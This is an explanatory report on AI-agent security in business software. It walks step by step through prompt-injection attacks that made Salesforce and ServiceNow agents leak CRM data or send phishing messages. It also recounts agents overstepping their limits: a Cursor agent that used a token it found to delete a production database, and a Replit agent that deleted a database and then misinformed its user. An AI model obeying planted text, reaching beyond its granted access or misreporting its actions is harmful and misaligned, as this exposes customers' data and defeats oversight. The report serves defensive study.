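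A filter works only if the identity check behind it is reliable. In the *Legacy Guide*'s password-reset example, the agent verifies a customer by matching an email address to an account. This is reasonable for a password reset, since the link goes to the address on file. It would be a poor check before showing order history because, as Salesforce warns in its security advice, a person could type in another customer's address. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* separates public actions, such as answering questions about company policy, from private ones that need authentication. It leaves the authentication to administrators at the company using the agent.

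Some rules are hard to enforce except by instructing the agent. Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* sets up an agent for a company's sales partners that may state commission rates but must not estimate the commission on a particular deal. Permissions can't prevent the estimate, because the agent needs to read the rates, and if the partner supplies the value of the deal, the agent can multiply the two. Salesforce recommends running each test many times, since the agent may answer the same question differently. That is sensible, although even a long run of correct refusals doesn't guarantee that the agent will refuse the next time.

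A service agent also uses instructions to determine when to pass a conversation to a human representative, according to Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*. The model therefore has to identify cases it can't handle. If a handover is compulsory, say for refunds above a certain amount, the company would do better to put the rule in a script or in the action's code. Salesforce's usage policy also requires a person to make the final decision on legal and other important matters, but the company has to build that step into the agent.

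### What the Trust Layer does

Salesforce's Trust Layer (also called the Einstein Trust Layer or Agentforce Trust Layer) adds company data to prompts, scans text for toxic language and keeps an audit trail. It also includes agreements with model providers. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) says that outside providers neither retain customer data nor train their models on it. If a company brings its own model, the company's contract with that model's provider applies instead.

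The Trust Layer's best-known function is data masking. It replaces names, identity numbers and other personal details with realistic substitutes before a prompt reaches the model, then restores the originals in the response. But Salesforce has turned masking off for Agentforce agents, as its *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* confirms. Masking still works in other features, such as suggested replies for service staff.

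Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed agents down and made their answers less accurate. For example, an agent needs to see an account's details to find similar ones. The reason is good, but companies can easily miss the change. When an Agentforce agent retrieves a customer's phone number, the model normally receives the real number, and the main protection is then the agreement on what the provider may keep. Yet Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, an article about agents for the German technology site heise, describes the Trust Layer as removing personal data before it reaches outside models.

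The Trust Layer doesn't determine which records an agent should be able to open, whether the agent has found the right order or whether a customer deserves a refund. Retention terms don't stop the agent from showing a record to the wrong person. Salesforce also has guardrails against prompt injection, but researchers have found ways to make agents leak records through web forms. According to the privacy FAQ, the company that deploys the agent is responsible for its output.

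### Whose permissions the agent uses

An employee agent, which helps a company's staff, normally runs as the employee who is logged in. A service agent, which talks to customers, runs as a dedicated agent user, an account that administrators assign to it.

Suppose several people ask a boiler manufacturer's agents to list the open support cases for a customer called Harbour Hotels. The agents all have an action that can look up cases.

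| Who asks | Running user | What the agent can find |
|---|---|---|
| The sales representative for Harbour Hotels | The representative | The cases, without any fields closed to sales staff |
| A representative for another region, who has no access to the account | That representative | Nothing |
| A visitor to the public website, where the agent user can read only help articles | The agent user | Help articles, but no cases |
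| The same visitor, after an administrator lets the agent user read all cases | The agent user | Harbour Hotels' cases, and every other customer's |

The administrator in the last row may have added the permission to get one feature working. But the service agent uses the same account for every conversation, so the extra access is available in all of them. Salesforce checks what the agent user may read, and that check doesn't distinguish a manager at Harbour Hotels from a stranger who has typed the hotel's name.

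The company can still protect the cases by writing the lookup action to return only a verified customer's own cases. This protection then depends entirely on the action being correct. If permissions are also narrow, a mistake in the action exposes much less.

A company can set up some flows and Apex code to run in system context, which bypasses limits on what the running user can see. An agent that calls such an action may receive records that its own account cannot open. Administrators therefore have to review the actions as well as the account's permissions.

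Salesforce says new agents start with no permissions, but warns that company-wide sharing defaults and the role hierarchy can expand their access unintentionally. *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* gives a good example of limited access, an agent for sales partners that can read help articles, read and write five fields of a support case, and read four fields of a contact.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Implementation Guide* says that agents respect licences and permissions, "so they always act securely". That doesn't follow, because an agent that respects its permissions can still act insecurely if those permissions are too broad.

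Salesforce offers additional security products that log which records and fields an agent retrieves and can block an unusually large query. These would help if an agent suddenly tried to read the whole customer database, but would probably be less useful against a slow leak, in which each conversation exposes one record that the visitor should not have seen.

### Which actions ask for confirmation

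The builder of a custom Agentforce action decides whether a person must confirm it, so Agentforce does not require confirmation for every change. In a tutorial on a flow that escalates support cases, Salesforce tells the builder to turn on "Require user confirmation" because the action changes records. This instruction implies that the setting is off by default for such an action. When it is on, the agent restates the case and the intended change, then waits for approval. In a Salesforce sample script, the setting is off for an action that only searches help articles.

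Agentforce Coworker, an assistant for employees, asks before it creates or updates a record. Administrators can turn off its ability to make changes for each data source separately. Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* notes that the assistant uses the employee's permissions but doesn't check them until the employee confirms the change. An employee may therefore approve a change that Salesforce then refuses. This is a nuisance rather than a security flaw, as long as the later check works.

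A restated change is easier to judge than a raw shell command, but the value of confirmation depends on who gives it. With an employee agent, the person confirming works for the company and may know whether the change is right. With a service agent, it is usually the customer, who can confirm that the agent has understood the request. A fraudster can do that just as easily, so confirmation can't replace the identity check or a coded limit on refunds.

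Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires software suppliers to document whether each custom action in their packages is for employee or service agents, and whether it returns public or nonpublic data. An action that is safe for employees may reveal nonpublic data in a public chat, and a company that installs the package may not notice this risk without the documentation.

### Opening the CRM to outside agents

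Salesforce now also lets agents from other companies work in its CRM. On 15 April 2026 it launched Headless 360, a set of tools for using Salesforce without its normal screens. Its more than 60 MCP tools and preconfigured coding skills give agents such as Claude Code and Codex live access to a company's data, workflows and business logic, according to the Indian Express article *What is Headless 360, Salesforce’s new suite of tools*. Companies could already connect their own agents through Salesforce's programming interfaces, but this took more technical work.

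In December 2026, Salesforce and OpenAI announced an enhanced ChatGPT plugin that connects to live CRM data through Salesforce's MCP server, as TechRadar's *Salesforce and OpenAI launch ChatGPTforce* reports. Employees can use the plugin, which is in beta, and can also hand ongoing work to dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working between conversations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that a customer's support problem has escalated, updates the briefing for a sales meeting and alerts the seller in Slack.

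OpenAI says that Salesforce applies the connected account's permissions and the company's business rules and required approvals. ChatGPT administrators decide whether the plugin can write to Salesforce, and users review proposed record updates on screen. A company that wants to start carefully can leave write access turned off.

But an outside agent runs in its own loop, so the final check on the answer and the subagents, filters and scripts that administrators built for an Agentforce agent do not automatically apply to it. Salesforce limits it mainly through the account's permissions and the rules built into the CRM. An employee may have much broader permissions than a carefully designed service agent, because employees need access for many different tasks and their managers trust them not to misuse it.

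If the outside agent has another tool that can send information out of the company, a Salesforce connection may be enough to complete Willison's lethal trifecta, because CRM records contain both private data and text that customers wrote.

Salesforce's data protection agreements with its model providers cover the models that Agentforce uses. But when an employee brings records into ChatGPT or Claude Code, the company presumably has to rely on its own contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and should check the retention terms before connecting the CRM.

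Salesforce's new pricing for outside agents depends on whom they work for. According to MarketBeat, Patrick Stokes, its president of applications and marketing, said that eligible editions include capacity for personal agents that act for individual users, while companies will pay for organisation-wide agents through usage credits. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) describes organisation-wide agents as more autonomous. The distinction is also useful for security, because a personal agent can use its user's permissions, while an organisation-wide agent needs its own identity, which could be given too much access, as could the account behind a service agent.

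### What the usage figures count

On 2 December 2026, Salesforce reported that its platform had delivered 15.2 billion "agentic work units" to date, nearly half of them (7.2 billion) in the quarter that ended on 31 October. The quarterly figure now includes Fin and Qualified, agents that Salesforce acquired, so it doesn't show how fast the older products grew.

Salesforce reported that weekly calls to its MCP servers rose more than sixfold from the previous quarter. It did not publish the number of calls, so the increase could have started from a small base. The growth still suggests that outside agents are becoming a significant route into the CRM, and that companies should include them when they review who can access customer data.

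Work units measure an agent's activity, whether or not the result is correct. An agent that changes the address on the wrong order still adds to the total, and correcting the mistake may add more. The total therefore can't show how many customers got the right answer or how many records an agent changed by mistake.

Salesforce's pricing for its Help Agent comes closer to measuring results. Under this "pay-per-resolution" model, a company doesn't pay for a conversation if the customer abandons it, gives negative feedback or ends up with a human representative, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*. But a customer who accepts a wrong answer would presumably still count as a success.

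TechTarget also reports Salesforce's claim that the agent on its own help site solved about two-thirds of customers' issues without human help. The site has since moved to Fin, which handles all of its traffic, so the claim applies to an earlier system.

### How well agents did on CRM tasks

Benchmarks with known answers can measure accuracy, which usage figures can't. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce's research division used artificial company data to test agents on 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once, but about 35% when they had to get the details from a simulated user over several turns, as service agents often must.

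The agents did best at following defined workflows, where the top ones succeeded in more than 83% of single-turn tasks. This fits Salesforce's later move towards scripts, which leave fewer decisions to the model.

The tested models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so neither 58% nor 35% is a fair estimate of how a new Agentforce deployment would perform. The benchmark also tested models in a research setup, not a company's finished agent with its own scripts and filters.

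Its confidentiality test is more relevant to how a company should design an agent. The researchers asked for information the agents should have withheld, such as other customers' private data, and the agents almost never refused unless their instructions covered confidentiality. Explicit instructions led to more refusals but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer models may handle this trade-off better. An agent can't disclose records it can't read, so a company can avoid part of the trade-off by giving the agent access only to the records it needs.

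## Data leaks through web forms: ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Many companies have a "contact sales" form on their website, which anyone can fill in without an account. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission in the CRM as a lead, the record of a possible customer. When an employee later asks an Agentforce agent about new leads, the agent reads what the sender wrote, and it can also open records that the sender cannot see.

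Security researchers have used web forms to get customer data out of Agentforce at least three times. Noma Security reported ForcedLeak in July 2025, and Capsule Security published a related flaw in April 2026. Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed, a group of three flaws, in June 2026, almost nine months after Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak. Salesforce has since fixed all of them. The published accounts describe researchers' tests, not thefts from real companies.

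### ForcedLeak: an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. The attack had five steps:

1. An outsider submits a lead with instructions for the agent in a free-text field.
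2. Salesforce stores the submission as an ordinary record, and nothing happens until somebody uses it.
3. An employee asks the agent about the lead. The model reads the planted text and follows it as if it were part of the employee's request.
4. The agent looks up other CRM data and includes it in the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the whole address, including the data, to an outside server.

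Salesforce had a defence against the last step, sending the data out. Its content security policy told the browser which sites a page could load material from. But one of the approved domains had expired, so anyone who registered it could have received the data. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, quotes Noma's list of the weaknesses involved, of which only the last concerns sending data out: poor validation of context, an overly permissive model and the bypass of this policy.

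To stop data from leaving, Salesforce had by 8 September 2025 secured the expired domain and begun to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses, for Agentforce, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The flaw became public on 25 September. PromptArmor explains that Salesforce removes any address that is not on the list when an agent's answer appears in the Salesforce web app.

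According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the filter breaks agents' links to outside sites, such as a feedback form or a supplier's documentation, unless administrators add each site to the list of trusted URLs.

Salesforce told Hackread that prompt injection remains "a complex and evolving area". The patches Salesforce described restrict where an agent can send its output, but they may not stop the model from following another planted instruction. Hackread also relays advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which is worth doing because fixing the filter doesn't delete text already planted.

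### SalesBleed: a gap in the filter and a route through Slack

Zenity started from the same web form. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian-language report, describes three problems:

- **Link filter:** an error in the Trusted URLs check let some unapproved addresses through, so the agent could again send out data in the address of an image.
- **Link previews:** Slack, the workplace messaging service, automatically fetches linked pages to build previews. A link that contained CRM data therefore leaked it as soon as it appeared in a message.
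- **Slack replies:** the agent could post in a work discussion without asking for confirmation, and without making clear who had initiated the message. A stranger who had filled in a web form could use the company's own agent to send phishing messages to its staff.

None of the leaks required an employee to click on anything. In the first, the agent could display a message saying that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already left. Poireault describes the route as DNS-based, meaning the data travelled in the lookups that computers use to find a site's address. An employee who saw the message would reasonably have concluded that the protection had worked and would have had no reason to report anything.

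Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026 and published its findings on 24 September. According to Antipov, who links to Zenity's report, the filter repair was confirmed on 19 August, a check on 20 August found that Slack messages now showed the right sender, and the whole chain was confirmed fixed on 21 September. Poireault gives 18 August for the filter repair, which may be the day Salesforce finished it. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

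| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | A public Web-to-Lead form | A public Web-to-Lead form |
| **Rights used** | Presumably those of the employee who asked about the lead | Those of the employee who asked, plus the agent's ability to post in Slack |
| **Way out** | An expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | A gap in the link filter, and Slack's link previews |
| **Repair** | Salesforce secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs | Salesforce corrected the filter, showed who had sent a Slack message and made confirmation the default for risky Slack actions |
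| **What remained** | The model could still follow instructions in a lead | The same weakness, and any planted leads that nobody had deleted |

### Capsule Security's findings: data sent by email

In April 2026, between these two disclosures, Capsule Security published a related flaw in Agentforce and another in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. An instruction in a public lead form could make the Agentforce agent email out CRM lead data, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). In Copilot Studio, text entered in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could trigger connected actions that emailed customer data to an attacker. Both companies have patched the flaws.

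OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered. Readers could take its headline to mean that criminals used them to steal data.

Microsoft gave its flaw a severity score of 7.5 and a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, Capsule considered this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. The CVE number has some practical value because security teams use the catalogue to track which of their products have had problems. The severity scores are a poor guide, since ForcedLeak got 9.4 for a very similar weakness.

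### Why blocking one exit did not remove the cause

In all these cases, the model followed text written by a stranger. They differed mostly in how the data got out. Salesforce dealt with an expired domain in 2025, Capsule found a route through email the following spring, and Zenity then found a gap in the link filter and another route through Slack. A filter that checks web addresses in an agent's answers does not affect emails that the agent sends through a separate action.

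In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Zenity, a crafted email could make Copilot put sensitive data into an image address, and a trusted Microsoft domain got the request past the content security policy. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot, again starting with emails.

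Zenity had also demonstrated attacks on many products at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Salesforce Einstein among them. The attacks used instructions hidden in ordinary-looking material. Most of the researchers behind these findings work for companies that sell protection for AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to publicise them. But Salesforce and Microsoft patched flaws, which is strong evidence that those flaws were real.

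Vendors could instead try to filter out planted instructions before they reach the agent. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) thought that Microsoft had fixed an earlier Copilot Studio flaw mainly by filtering prompts, and doubted that this dealt with the underlying problem. A prompt filter has to recognise a malicious request in any wording. An outgoing filter is simpler because it only has to check whether an address is on a list, but SalesBleed showed that programmers can make mistakes even in that check.

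Salesforce was still right to restrict where agents can send data, because an attacker who can't receive the data gains much less from a successful injection. But this protection depends on the approved sites staying safe. One domain that was safe when Salesforce approved it became unsafe when its registration lapsed, without anyone changing a setting. Administrators also have a reason to keep adding sites, because their agents' links break otherwise, and much less reason to remove old ones.

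### Would narrower permissions have helped?

Narrower permissions for the running user would have reduced the loss but probably not prevented it. Antipov reports that in SalesBleed, the agent could reach other records only if the employee using it had access to them. If the boiler manufacturer in the Harbour Hotels example received a planted lead, the agent could leak one region's accounts when that region's sales representative asked about the lead, and every region's when the sales director asked for a summary of the week's leads.

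The attacker doesn't choose which employee asks the agent about the lead, but can wait, because the lead stays in the CRM and each new request about it is another chance for the planted text to work. A company that gives most of its staff narrow access and a few managers very broad access is therefore still exposed through those managers.

An employee agent also needs nearly as much access as the employee's job requires, so narrowing the agent's actions may help more than restricting its access. Zenity, quoted by Poireault, says its injection "could have asked for anything" that the agent's Query Records tool could reach. An action that returned only the lead in question would leave an attacker very little to steal.

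A salesperson usually wants to know whether an enquiry comes from an existing customer. A company could have ordinary code check the customer list and return only "yes" or "no" to the agent, which would not need access to the list itself. This takes more work than turning on a general query tool, and the company has to repeat that work for each question staff want answered, but it keeps text from strangers away from most of the private data.

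None of this would have prevented the phishing messages, since the agent didn't need customer records to write them. The table shows how much each control would have helped against the two kinds of harm in SalesBleed.

| Control | CRM data sent out through a link or image | Phishing message in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter on outgoing links** | Stops it, if the filter covers every route | Stops only messages that need an unapproved link |
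| **Narrower access to records** | Reduces what can leak | No effect |
| **Confirmation before posting** | No effect on an image in the agent's own answer | Stops it, if the employee reads the message and refuses |
| **Deleting planted leads** | Prevents further leaks | Prevents further messages |

### ServiceNow: agents that pass on planted instructions

Another way to limit an agent is to divide its work among several agents with narrow jobs. ServiceNow, which sells companies software for handling IT problems and other support requests, does this in its Now Assist product. One agent might read a support ticket, a second might look up customer records and a third might update the system. The agents can find one another and ask for help.

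Aaron Costello, who leads cloud software research at the security company AppOmni, found in 2025 that cooperation between agents could spread an attack. In one test, described in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he put an instruction in a support ticket. An agent with a simple task, such as categorising tickets, followed the instruction and called on other agents that could read records and send email. Together, the agents could send him data from someone else's ticket.

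AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection and says it worked even with Now Assist's protection features enabled. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers could also use it to change records and gain further access rights. Each agent had a narrow job, but together they had the lethal trifecta: private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Dividing work among agents gives little protection if the agent that reads strangers' text can call the others.

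ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed" and did not treat the finding as a vulnerability. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks, crediting him and AppOmni. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow planned no other changes, and AdExchanger later found that the feature was still on by default.

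The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since Costello himself says that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default configuration. They disagree about who should have to act. ServiceNow expects customers who don't want agents to recruit one another to find the settings and change them. Costello thinks the feature should be off until a customer turns it on, and points out that the settings are easy to overlook. His position is stronger, because a company that has never considered the risk is the least likely to look for the setting.

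### The dispute over mandatory confirmation

Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix would be to put a human in the loop. He acknowledged that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. AppOmni recommends supervised execution, in which a person oversees what the agents do, along with separating the agents' duties. It also recommends its own monitoring product.

The argument for ServiceNow's design is that specialised agents can combine their skills on a larger job without a person managing every handover. If an employee had to approve each one, the company might save little time. Customers who want supervision can already configure it.

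Separating the agents' duties, as AppOmni advises, would have broken the chain in Costello's test without human approval, provided that the agent reading tickets could not reach one that sends email. His "only way" is therefore too strong. Requiring confirmation of every step would also produce routine prompts that people approve by habit, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

Confirmation is much more promising when it is limited to a few actions with clear consequences. An employee who is asked to confirm an email to an outside address, and can see another customer's details in it, has a good chance of spotting the problem. Salesforce took roughly this approach after SalesBleed by requiring confirmation for risky actions in Slack.

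The confirmation also has to come before any data leaves the company. Antipov mentions a flaw found in September in the coding tool Kiro, where data could reach an attacker's server before the user approved it. A confirmation rule would not have stopped the image leak in SalesBleed, because the agent was only answering the employee's question and the browser sent the data out when it loaded the image.

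If a company wants agents to process support tickets overnight, it can't rely on a person to confirm their actions. Allowing the agents to email only the person who opened the ticket doesn't make email safe, since that person may be the attacker. The company could restrict the agents to fixed messages that cannot include data from other records, or hold their emails until someone reads them in the morning.

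## The PocketOS deletion: how a coding agent erased a production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, the AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a problem in staging, the company's test environment. The deletion involved no attacker, whereas the attacks on Salesforce and ServiceNow began with text that an outsider had planted.

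### What happened on 24 April

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave this sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
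3. It looked for a token that would let it control Railway's service and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

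On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

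Railway confirms the last part of this sequence. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API deleted it immediately. The earlier steps come from Crane's account. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, he later showed a ServiceNow interviewer the project's rules, the file with the token and the session log. That makes his account more credible, although ServiceNow was also promoting a product for controlling agents.

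Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic answered ABC News's request for comment. The lack of Cursor's account is an important gap, because Crane does not say in his post which approval settings were on. He quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop actions that would destroy production environments. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News says Crane also claimed that the agent was in plan mode, which is supposed to prevent changes, but the commenter doubts this. If the agent was in plan mode, Cursor's software failed, but if PocketOS had let it run commands without approval, the guardrail may have been off.

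It is also unclear why a fix for staging reached production. The two environments may have shared a volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one.

### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion. Crane said on Sunday 26 April that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, counting from when he and Crane connected. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

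Crane published his post before the recovery, so early reports based on it, such as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describe a company piecing its records together by hand. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still includes "significant data loss".

The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* is harder to dismiss because it covers the recovery and still reports a three-month gap in the recovered data. But that gap, from the last external backup to the deletion, is the one Crane had on Saturday, before Railway stepped in. The article most likely combined the situations before and after the recovery. Crane and Railway agree that the data came back, and Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, had no obvious reason to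 protect the company. No outsider appears to have checked the restored records.

The "30-hour outage" in the OECD summary is also doubtful. Thirty hours is the time between the deletion and Crane's writing about it. By then his customers were working again with old data, and they waited roughly another day for the recent records.

### Why the "confession" is not evidence of a reason

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied with a list of the rules it had broken, starting with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing" and, in the title of his post, a confession.

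A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by predicting what text should come next. Given a set of rules, a record of a deletion and a demand to know why, an apology that cites the rules is a very likely continuation, regardless of what caused the deletion. The model keeps no separate record of its motives to look up afterwards. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the reply came from the original session or a new one. In a new session, the model's only information about the deletion would have been the text somebody gave it.

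Anyone with the project's files can check that the rules existed, and Railway's records show the deletion, but nothing outside the reply confirms that the agent guessed. If the agent wrote about its plan before sending the request, that text in the session log would be better evidence than a later answer, though it may also leave out what determined the model's choice.

Admirers and critics of the reply tend to overlook that the agent apologised for breaking a rule that did not literally cover what it had done. The rule it quoted about destructive actions forbids destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose, but a program that enforced it word for word would have allowed the deletion.

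An earlier case shows that such statements can mislead. In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking when its queries came back empty. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back.

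### Five causes and the controls that were missing

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Many commenters on Hacker News blame Crane, who had left a powerful token in a file and relied on one company for both his database and his recent backups. ServiceNow argues that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did. This understates the model's part, since deleting storage is a bad way to deal with a credential mismatch. But a tired programmer could have made the same mistake with the same token, and the other four causes in the table would have made it just as damaging.

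| What went wrong | Control that would have stopped or limited the loss | Does it depend on the model behaving well? |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent guessed** that the deletion was safe | An instruction to check first and ask before deleting | Yes. The agent already had an instruction not to guess |
| **The token was within reach**, in an unrelated file | Production credentials kept where the agent cannot read them | No |
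| **The token's scope** included deleting storage, though PocketOS needed it only for domains | A token that can change domains and nothing else | No |
| **The API had no confirmation step** and deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the owner can undo the deletion, or approval by a person through a separate channel | No, provided that the agent can't end the delay or give the approval |
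| **The backups were in the same place** as the data | A recent copy elsewhere, which the agent's credentials cannot delete | No |

A sandbox without network access, like Codex's default, would have blocked the request to Railway. But an agent that works on a staging environment hosted by Railway may need to contact Railway, and the same API serves production, so a list of approved addresses can't block one without blocking the other. The credential determines which environment a request can change. The agent should therefore have had one that worked only in staging, with the production token stored where the agent couldn't reach it.

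Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, which makes every token "effectively root", or all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment, but that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

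Railway is right that PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but that might not have saved the database. Railway's tokens can be limited to one environment, such as production, but not to particular kinds of action. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live services, it needed a token for production, and that token could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Railway did offer permissions for particular actions through OAuth, a login system for outside apps, but by Abdelwahab's description, not for the tokens that people store in files.

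Crane complains that Railway never asked him to type "DELETE" to confirm the deletion. Several commenters on Hacker News point out that the agent would have typed it. One writes that agents will "happily automate away intentional friction", even when a deletion takes two requests instead of one. They are right about any confirmation the agent can give by itself.

Another commenter describes a better version, in which the first request deletes nothing and returns a list of what would be deleted, with a one-time code to proceed. If the agent really had mistaken production for staging, the list might have corrected it, but the model would still have had to read the list and stop. Crane's own proposal is stricter and requires a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. This would have worked at PocketOS, but it is hard to apply to every deletion because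 companies rely on automated jobs to delete temporary copies and old test environments all day.

A delay suits those jobs better, because nobody has to approve anything and the owner can reverse a mistake. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the API did not. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even an hour would have been enough. A delay helps much less with damage that nobody notices for a week.

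Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups protect against a bad software update but not against the loss of the volume. PocketOS had an older copy that survived, and its age determined how much data the company stood to lose. A daily copy held with another provider would have reduced three months of missing bookings to one day at most. That copy also needs its own credential, so that an agent holding the token that deletes the database cannot delete the copy too.

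### What Railway repaired

After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and delayed backup deletion too. Abdelwahab says this means the same problem "can't happen moving forward". The delay is a good fix because it works regardless of what the agent intends or which token it finds.

It is less certain whether Railway's April repair covers whole projects. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, a thread on Railway's support forum, Subham asked for a deleted project to be restored. Support replied that deletions through the API or the command line "take effect immediately and permanently" and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. If that exchange came after the repair, either the repair doesn't cover whole projects or the support staff hadn't heard about it.

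Railway also has a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators block certain actions by other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet, and neither would have prevented a deletion. He recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser and picks the projects an agent may reach. This leaves no token on the disk, so the PocketOS agent would have had none to find there. But he overstates the protection when he claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue", since an agent can misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project.

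Other Railway customers may not get the help that PocketOS got. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, and The Deep Dive reports that Cooper used these for PocketOS. In that case, Crane had a post with millions of views and the chief executive's attention. When persone950, in *Database Recovery*, asked for help after the accidental deletion of a production database, Railway's automated reply was, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." Another customer, shkumbin, pleaded for a one-time exception in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request* and was told that Railway reserves its own recovery tools for catastrophes. Neither customer mentions an agent, but the policy would apply in the same way if one had caused the loss.

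### Other reported losses

The PocketOS deletion is unusually well documented because the customer and the hosting company both described it and agree on most of what happened. The evidence for other cases varies widely.

| Case | Reported loss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Replit, July 2025** | A live database, which the user recovered | Fairly strong. The user posted about it as it happened, and Replit's chief executive responded |
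| **Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, 2025** | A user's files | Weak. It rests on one user's post, which has since disappeared |
| **Claude Code, September 2026** | 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds | Weak to moderate. A news site reported it and Reddit users discussed it, but the cause needs a session log |
| **A television series, October 2026** | The finished edit of a season, weeks before release | Weak. The press report itself is hedged with "reportedly" |

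The Replit case resembles PocketOS most closely. In both, the agent's access let it proceed despite instructions that should have stopped it. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back because a usable copy existed where the agent couldn't access it.

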